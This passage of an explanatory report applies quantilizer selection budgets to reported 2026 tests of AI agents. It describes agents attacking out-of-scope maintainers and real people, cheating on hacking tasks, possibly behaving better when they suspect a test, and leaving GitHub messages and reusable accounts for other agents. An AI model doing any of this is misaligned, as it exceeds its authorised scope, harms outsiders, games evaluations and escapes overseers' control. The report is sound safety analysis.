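Most of the base harm rates in the water company's examples are one in 1,000 or lower. In 2026, tests of AI agents found much higher rates of some unwanted behaviour, often between 5% and 30% of runs. At such rates, a tolerance of 1% leaves no selection budget. But the testers switched off safeguards in most of these tests and often chose difficult situations, so these are not the harm rates of the products people use.

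### A 6.3% rate against a tolerance of 1%

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets malicious code into software that the target relies on. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents hard hacking challenges and told them which networks they could attack. Most agents began with a summary of failed earlier attempts and seemed to have internet access. The researchers recorded how often an agent attacked an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source program. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so no real person was at risk. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run.

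OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and its newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If a whole run counts as one decision and τ is 1%, the budget for GPT-5.6 Sol is

log2(0.01/0.063) = log2(0.159) ≈ −2.66 bits.

A single unselected run already carries 6.3 times the tolerated risk. A developer would have to reduce p to 1% before using one run, and to 0.01% before choosing the best of 100. The budget for GPT-6 Astra is −4.87 bits.

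Sampling error does not change this conclusion. With 500 independent runs, the 95% range for GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be about 4.5% to 8.8%, which gives a budget between −2.2 and −3.1 bits. The real range is probably wider because runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other. Some runs also ended before the agent could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Souly and colleagues had turned off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. If the classifiers missed 1% of attacks and stopped 10% of all runs, p would fall to 0.07% and the budget would rise to 3.84 bits, enough for best-of-14. The 1% and 10% are only illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real figures. An AI model also wrote the scenarios using guidance on which situations were likely to provoke such attacks, so the rate in ordinary hacking challenges could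 be much lower.

### Budgets from other tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge by seven models, with live internet access and the classifiers off. In ten of these runs, in July 2026, AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people outside the test, a pooled rate of 8.2%. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, so its own rate was 21%, and a budget based on the pooled rate would be 1.35 bits too large for it.

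AISI has also measured cheating, which its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor reviewed each run, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

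*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later ran the simulated attack test on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1%.

| Behaviour | Model | Rate | Budget in bits if τ is 10% | Budget in bits if τ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated supply-chain attack, first test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.67 | −2.66 |
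| Simulated supply-chain attack, first test | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | −1.55 | −4.87 |
| Simulated supply-chain attack, later test | Mythos 5 | 60% | −2.58 | −5.91 |
| Simulated supply-chain attack, later test | Opus 5 | 1% | 3.32 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | −1.07 | −4.39 |
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs | 1.81 | −1.51 |
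| Cheating on hacking tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 0.36 | −2.96 |
| Cheating on hacking tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | −0.50 | −3.82 |

Even with a tolerance of 10%, several of these budgets are too small for best-of-2, which uses one bit. Some rates are also very uncertain. An observed rate of one run in 35 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.07% to 15%, a range of 7.7 bits.

In the later test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code. Assuming each of the 100 scenarios ran five times, as in the first test, the 95% upper bound on p would be 0.6% if all 500 runs were independent and 3% if runs of the same scenario always had the same outcome. With τ at 1%, a bound of 0.6% allows 0.74 bits of selection and a bound of 3% allows none.

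The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack in early testing and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a reduction of 2.67 bits. OpenAI notes that in the July incident, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

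Automated replies can also affect p. In the ten scenarios without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply was a standard message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the model treated this as permission. The base distribution therefore includes the prompt and the software around the model, so a developer who changes either has to measure p again.

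### When cheating earns the best score

In AISI's hacking tasks, a model must find a hidden string of characters called a flag. If a company kept running GPT-5.6 Sol on such a task until one run found the flag, then used that run, it would in effect be quantilizing with q equal to the share of runs that succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of AISI's runs. If every cheating run found the flag, the effect of selection would depend on how often honest runs found it.

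| Honest runs that find the flag | All runs that find the flag (q) | Bits of selection | Chance that the selected run cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.3% | 0.13 | 13.8% |
| 5% | 17.0% | 2.56 | 74.2% |
| 0.1% | 12.7% | 2.98 | 99.3% |

In all three rows, cheating reaches the 2^b p limit exactly, because selection never rejects a cheating run. Selecting for success hardly changes the cheating rate on an easy task, but on a nearly impossible task, a successful run is almost certain to be a cheat. Some of the July runs may have been close to the nearly impossible case, since a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

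Best-of-n approaches its limit in the same way. If cheating runs always outscored honest ones, the best of four runs would be a cheating run 41.6% of the time, and the best of eight would be one 66% of the time. The simpler limit, np, gives 50.4% for four runs and exceeds 100% for eight.

In practice, some cheating attempts fail and reviewers catch others. AISI checks transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published capability results. But it says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

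The July incident shows that harmful runs don't always score well. According to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), none of Mythos 5's runs with unsanctioned actions found the flag, so selecting a successful run would have excluded them all. Alert humans, online platforms' defences and agents running out of tokens were among the reasons these runs failed. With more tokens, some might have succeeded, and selection would then have favoured them.

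### How harm grows with the number of runs

AISI's published rates are for single runs. How quickly harm grows with n depends on how evenly the risk is spread across scenarios. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 6.3% chance of attacking in every scenario, the chance of at least one attack in five runs would be 27.8%. If a tenth of the scenarios carried all the risk, with a 63% chance of an attack in each run, the average across all scenarios would be 9.9%. More runs would barely raise that average, because five runs would already produce an attack in almost every risky scenario.

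The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, with p averaged over scenarios, therefore gives an upper limit, and the real growth may be much slower. AISI ran each scenario five times, so its results can be used to check this. If attacks occurred in about 28 of the 100 scenarios, the risk would be spread roughly evenly across them, while a count near 10 would mean it was concentrated. In that case, a user in one of the risky scenarios would have a chance of over 99% of seeing an attack in five runs, however low the average was.

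The formula also assumes that runs do not influence each other. In July, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A harm rate measured on isolated runs would not be an upper bound on the harm rate for runs that can influence each other.

Selection also cannot undo actions that agents take while producing candidates. At Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43, ten live runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action, whichever run the company then chose.

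### From waiting times to an allowed n

A developer can also directly estimate a safe number of candidates for each prompt. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) study how many responses a language model writes to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If responses are independent, the chance that the first unsafe one appears within n samples equals the harm limit for best-of-n, so a lower bound on the number of samples needed to reach it is also a limit on n.

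Some prompts might need around 10^8 samples before an unsafe response became likely, so sampling every prompt until one appears is impractical. Davidov and colleagues therefore use survival analysis, a branch of statistics often applied to medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the trial ends. They stop sampling each prompt after a set number of responses. If none of those was unsafe, they know only that getting an unsafe response would take more samples than that.

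The method first trains a model on some of the prompts to predict waiting times. These predictions may be too optimistic, so the researchers correct them using a separate set of prompts. For each possible level of caution, they estimate how often an unsafe response arrives earlier than predicted. They can check this only for prompts they sampled for long enough, so they give those prompts extra weight to represent the rest. For example, a prompt that had a 1 in 4 chance of being sampled for long enough counts four times. The researchers then choose the least cautious level at which unsafe responses arrive early no more often than the user allows.

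Davidov and colleagues decide how long to sample each prompt, so they know these chances exactly, whereas earlier survival methods usually had to estimate them. They can also sample more efficiently by basing the number of samples for each prompt on its predicted waiting time. In experiments on toxic text from the language model Llama 3.2, this approach gave more reliable bounds than methods that did not adapt to the prompt.

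To turn the result into a selection budget, the developer sets the allowed rate of early unsafe responses to τ. If a prompt's lower bound is 101, the first 100 responses should all be safe, so the system may draw 100 responses and keep the best, which uses up to 6.64 bits. A bound of 4 allows three responses, or 1.58 bits, and a bound of 1 allows none.

Unlike a budget based on an average base rate, this method lets the system use more bits on prompts that look easy. The calibration checks the varying limits, so a prompt that looks easy but soon produces an unsafe response counts against them.

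The guarantee is an average over prompts, so a few prompts could still be very dangerous. It also has an error term that is large compared with the tolerances in a selection budget. For the simplest version of the method, with 10,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, that term is at least 4.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take at least 21 million prompts. The method is therefore more useful for fairly common harms, such as toxic language, than for very rare ones.

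### Trained models as base distributions

Current AI agents do more than imitate people, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours completing tasks contributed to the unsanctioned attacks, but they had little information about how developers trained the models.

Such a model can still serve as a base distribution if tests show that its own p is low enough. A developer can use an earlier model's rate only if they know the largest factor, R, by which further training raised the probability of any action, and they must then subtract log2(R) bits from the earlier budget.

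In AISI's first test, GPT-6 Astra attacked 4.6 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a budget based on the older model would have been 2.2 bits too large. But one of OpenAI's tests, which covered similar behaviour, would have suggested that GPT-6 Astra was the safer model. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the test measures whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards.

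A low rate may also reflect a lack of ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Training that made a model better at getting past such obstacles could raise p even if the model became no more willing to attack.

It is harder to measure p on the new model if the model can recognise a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models suspected this much more often and attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models are safer or just better at spotting tests. If a model attacked in 1% of all test runs, and every attack came from the tenth of runs where it suspected nothing, its attack rate without suspicion would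 be 10%. A budget based on the 1% rate would then be 3.32 bits too large.

GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem, since it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more often because it believed nobody could get hurt. Souly and colleagues still consider its behaviour concerning because it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

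A developer could instead keep the older model as the base distribution and cap how far the new model's probabilities may rise above the older model's, as Prinster and colleagues do with a safe policy. But the cap would also limit what the new model gained from training. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate were 1 in 1,000, a cap of 3 bits would limit the newer models' success rate to 0.8%.

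To use the new model's abilities in full, the developer has to make it the base distribution and pay to measure its p. The median cost of a run in that test was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, the 30,000 harmless runs needed for an upper bound on p of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $13 million and $5 million respectively, not including the cost of checking the transcripts.

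## Weighing the gain from selection against the harm it allows

Using all of a selection budget can be a mistake, because each extra bit of selection doubles the upper limit on harm but usually raises the score by less than the previous bit did. A company that can measure harms and gains in the same units can instead look for the amount of selection with the best guaranteed result.

### Choosing the fraction with the best guarantee

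Taylor derives this approach from Goodhart's law. Suppose the score overestimates a plan's true value by at most k on average across the base distribution. A maximizer could pick a plan that the engineer would almost never write, and the score could be wildly wrong about that plan without affecting the average much. Against the worst errors that k allows, the best response is a quantilizer with some fraction q, unless even that cannot guarantee more than doing nothing would. According to Carey's statement of the guarantee, if hidden effects are never beneficial, the average true value after selection is at least

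E_Q[score] − k/q.

Selecting from a smaller top fraction q raises the average score but also the possible hidden harm. If scores range evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed average value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is highest when q = √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best choice is to select from the top 10%, which is 3.32 bits of selection. This guarantees an average value of 0.90, compared with 0.495 without selection.

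Suppose the water company's savings are spread evenly from £0 to £10,000 and contamination would cost £5 million. If one in 100,000 of the engineer's plans would cause contamination, the average hidden cost is £50 per plan, or 0.005 of the largest saving.

| Share of plans kept | Bits | Average saving | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed value | Chance of contamination, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
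| All | 0 | £5,000 | £50 | £4,950 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 50% | 1 | £7,500 | £100 | £7,400 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Top 10% | 3.32 | £9,500 | £500 | £9,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 6.64 | £9,950 | £5,000 | £4,950 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 9.97 | £9,995 | £50,000 | −£40,005 | 1 in 100 |

Beyond 3.32 bits, savings can hardly rise, while the possible harm keeps growing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar rise and fall in true quality. In the robot-control tests in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), larger values of n increasingly favoured overrated candidates.

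At the best fraction, the guaranteed value of £9,000 equals the saving from the worst plan the system keeps. This equality holds for any smooth distribution of scores. The guaranteed value is the total score of the kept plans minus k, all divided by q, so admitting a few more plans raises it whenever they score above its current level. The company can therefore find the right cut-off from a sample of scores without knowing the shape of the distribution.

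If all the savings lay within a range of £100, it would be best not to select at all, because there would be too little to gain. Hidden benefits also reduce the best amount of selection. If a plan could have a hidden benefit of up to h, the formula becomes q = √(2(k + h)). With h at £1,000, the best choice is the top 46%, or 1.13 bits, and the guarantee falls to about £6,420.

### When the best fraction and the budget disagree

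The company's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows 6.64 bits. Using all of them would guarantee £4,950, the same as taking an unselected plan. The company would do better to use only 3.32 bits.

With a stricter tolerance of 1 in 50,000, the budget is one bit. The best fraction would then exceed the limit by a factor of five, so the company has to accept the lower guarantee of £7,400. In general, it should use the smaller of the budget and the number of bits the best fraction requires.

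New information also affects the two calculations differently. If p falls to a quarter of its value, the budget grows by two bits, but the best fraction changes by only one bit because it depends on the square root of k. If contamination becomes four times as harmful, the best amount of selection falls by one bit and the budget stays the same.

The choice of fraction is fairly robust to errors in k. If the true average hidden cost were £200 instead of £50, the top 10% would still guarantee £7,500, only £500 less than the best choice. However, this method requires putting a price on contamination, so a large enough saving can justify any risk. A company that refuses to trade contamination risk for savings still needs the cap.

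### A similar bound for corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states of an environment and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In some states, called corrupt, the reward the agent observes is wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

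Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Let S_δ be the number of states that reach this threshold, and c the number of corrupt states. In the worst case, every corrupt state reaches the threshold but is really worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ(1 − c/S_δ).

This contains the same ratio as the selection budget. If the base distribution is uniform over all S states, the base rate p of corrupt states is c/S and the fraction q of states kept is S_δ/S. So c/S_δ equals p/q, or 2^b p.

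Raising δ improves the reward in the sound states but leaves fewer states to choose from. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful: at least half are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on. The best guarantee then comes from δ = 1 − √(c/S), where c/S is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.97. The agent keeps at least 3.2% of the states, which is at most 5 bits of selection, and earns an average true reward of at least about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can earn almost no true reward.

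The result also holds only if the agent can stay in any state, which is rarely possible outside simple problems. When it can't, it has to choose among policies, and picking a high-scoring policy at random may give little protection. If many routes lead to one corrupt state, most of the high-scoring policies may get their reward there. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that spreads its choice over the states that supply the reward, but they say it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

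### Tests on a grid and in three games

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal squares were worth 0.9. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and earned a true reward of at most about 0.03. With four goal squares, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, although results varied widely between runs.

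With one goal square and δ at 0.8, the average was 0.05. The formula gives a minimum of 0.4 if the agent chooses evenly between the goal and the corrupt square, so this agent evidently did not choose evenly.

Carey's 2019 experiments with a car, a hopping robot and pinball used more complex tasks. The car earned points for being far to the right, so the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. Carey recorded 901 runs of the car task, and he and a student volunteer produced 3,835 runs of the hopping robot in about four hours. The pinball games came from an existing dataset. Carey trained neural networks to copy either all the runs or only the best 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%.

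The quantilizers clearly succeeded with the hopping robot only at the 1% setting, or 6.64 bits of selection. Selection of 1 to 3.32 bits made little difference. The 1% setting also left the networks only about 38 robot runs and four pinball games to learn from. In pinball, even the flawed score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the networks did not reliably learn what made the best games better.

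### How much a few bits can buy

The hopping results fit a common objection to quantilizers, that a small budget gains little. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top 0.1% about 3.4, and the top millionth about 4.9. Going from the top 0.1% (about 10 bits) to the top millionth (about 20 bits) adds only about 1.6 standard deviations but raises the limit on harm by another factor of 1,000. Best-of-n has a similar tradeoff. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the selected response outscores an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), while the loss from errors in the score can grow with √n.

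*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, argues that power and danger rise together. A language model that imitates a good person will almost never solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry or produce a plan to take over the world, and drawing many samples makes both more likely. The unusual samples might include the best idea of an exceptional biologist, but also the output of a deceptive AI posing as one. The method gains only log2(1/q) bits for about 1/q samples, so developers might do better to train a larger model.

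Selection does raise the limits on success and harm by the same factor, but they can start from very different levels. Let g be the share of ordinary plans that achieve what the company wants. Making success nearly certain takes at least log2(1/g) bits, and the budget allows log2(τ/p), so the budget can be enough only if

g ≥ p/τ.

With p at 1 in 100,000 and τ at 1 in 1,000, g has to be at least 1%. Good pumping plans could easily be that common. But if a language model solved an open scientific problem once in a billion samples, 6.64 bits of selection would raise the chance to only 1 in 10 million. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that the value of quantilizing depends on how many good solutions there are relative to corrupt ones.

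They think the comparison would be favourable in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilizer could therefore probably choose from a wide range of winning strategies while giving up only about 20% of the score.

Most of a quantilizer's usefulness thus has to come from its base distribution. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly replies that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate their training data. The approach works when the data are safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worries less about the trade-off between power and safety than about unsafe training data.

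The commenter also suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeated sampling. This would save computation but would not reduce the bits of selection used, because a faithful copy of the selected distribution has the same harm rate.

Another objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to short answers, so anyone who considers short answers a poor way to control an AI could reject quantilizers for the same reason. An optimizer limited to n bits has about 2^n possible answers. If the base distribution favours short outputs, the best of these answers has a probability of roughly 2^-n, so a quantilizer that samples from about the top 2^-n of the distribution does at least as well. The optimizer can also match the quantilizer by using a fixed pseudo-random procedure that lists strategies from the base distribution. A strategy from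 the top 2^-n should appear within a small multiple of 2^n entries, and the optimizer can identify it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

But the comparison again depends on the base distribution. If the list contains the engineer's plans, a 10-bit answer picks one of 1,024 competent plans, and the best-of-n bound limits the harm to 1,024 times the base rate. An optimizer that had to write its own plan in 10 bits could write only about one letter. The two methods are also equivalent only to within a constant number of bits. An extra 20 bits hardly matters when n is very large, but it would multiply the limit on harm by about a million.

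### When the best-scoring plans are all harmful

A good base distribution cannot make up for a score that rewards harm. Suppose the only way to save more than £9,000 is to let the pressure in the mains drop too far. Every plan in the top 10% is then harmful, and a quantilizer with 3.32 bits will always choose one. The bound still holds, because 10% of the engineer's plans must be harmful. With a correct estimate of p, the company would have had no selection budget and would have had to change the score.

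The problem is easier to overlook if only the top 0.1% of plans are harmful. The top 10% then contains one harmful plan in 100, but a quantilizer that keeps only the top 0.1% always causes harm. Keeping a much larger share makes harm less likely but lets in more mediocre plans.

The company could instead keep every plan that scores within 10% of the best one. This would exclude mediocre plans but set no fixed limit on the probability ratio. In the four-plan example, the best plan saves £100,000 and the next best £40,000, so only the best would qualify and its probability would rise from 5% to 100%.

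Capping the score at a level that many safe plans reach is more promising. If the company counted every saving above £8,000 as £8,000, a fifth of all plans would tie for the top score. If tied plans shared the chance of selection proportionally, the harmful 0.1% would have at most a 0.5% chance of selection, however small a fraction the system was set to keep.

### Limiting a very capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also finds that limited optimization can be better than either none or full optimization. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The designers specify this objective before the agent learns about the environment, and it only approximates what they want.

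Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. A robot running an untrained neural network, for example, would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. They expect a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal to do far worse, because it might rearrange the whole world to achieve that goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

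They then prove a lower limit on how much information about the designers' wishes an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. The limit rises as safe outcomes become rarer and as each outcome becomes harder to bring about. If even a capable agent could achieve a given outcome in only one environment in a million, the objective must identify about a million safe outcomes so that one of them is likely to be achievable. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

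This requirement depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal's average value plus half its standard deviation is 0.001, and the chance of achieving any given outcome is one in a million, the formula requires about 4 million bits. People could in principle supply these by answering 4 million yes-or-no questions. The main proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe provides no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value, but the requirement remains large if each group is hard to achieve.

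Their proposed way out is to limit the agent's capabilities. They start with P0, an even mixture of the best policies that use no information, and choose the distribution P that maximizes

λ × (expected score) − KL(P‖P0).

A larger λ means stronger optimization. The proof of Goldilocks' law shows that, however little information the objective is allowed to contain, some objective and some positive λ give a better average result than P0, provided only that the policies in P0 sometimes differ in true value. A suitable limit on optimization therefore exists, but the law gives no way to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

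This limit penalizes the average log ratio, whereas a selection budget caps the largest one. The solution, exponential reweighting, does have a maximum ratio if the policies' expected scores lie within a limited range. But the theorem is about average value, not the probability of a particular harm, so the bits it uses might still exceed the budget. The information in the objective is also measured in bits, but those bits measure how much the designers have communicated, not how selective the agent is.

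The starting point also differs. The engineer's plans already keep the water running, but a few bits of selection among policies that mostly do nothing may produce very little.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits its value. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what its designers want, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The water company could use similar feedback to add some of the hidden costs to its score. If this reduced k from £50 to £20, the best choice would move from the top 10% to the top 6.3% (3.98 bits), and the guaranteed value would rise from £9,000 to about £9,370.
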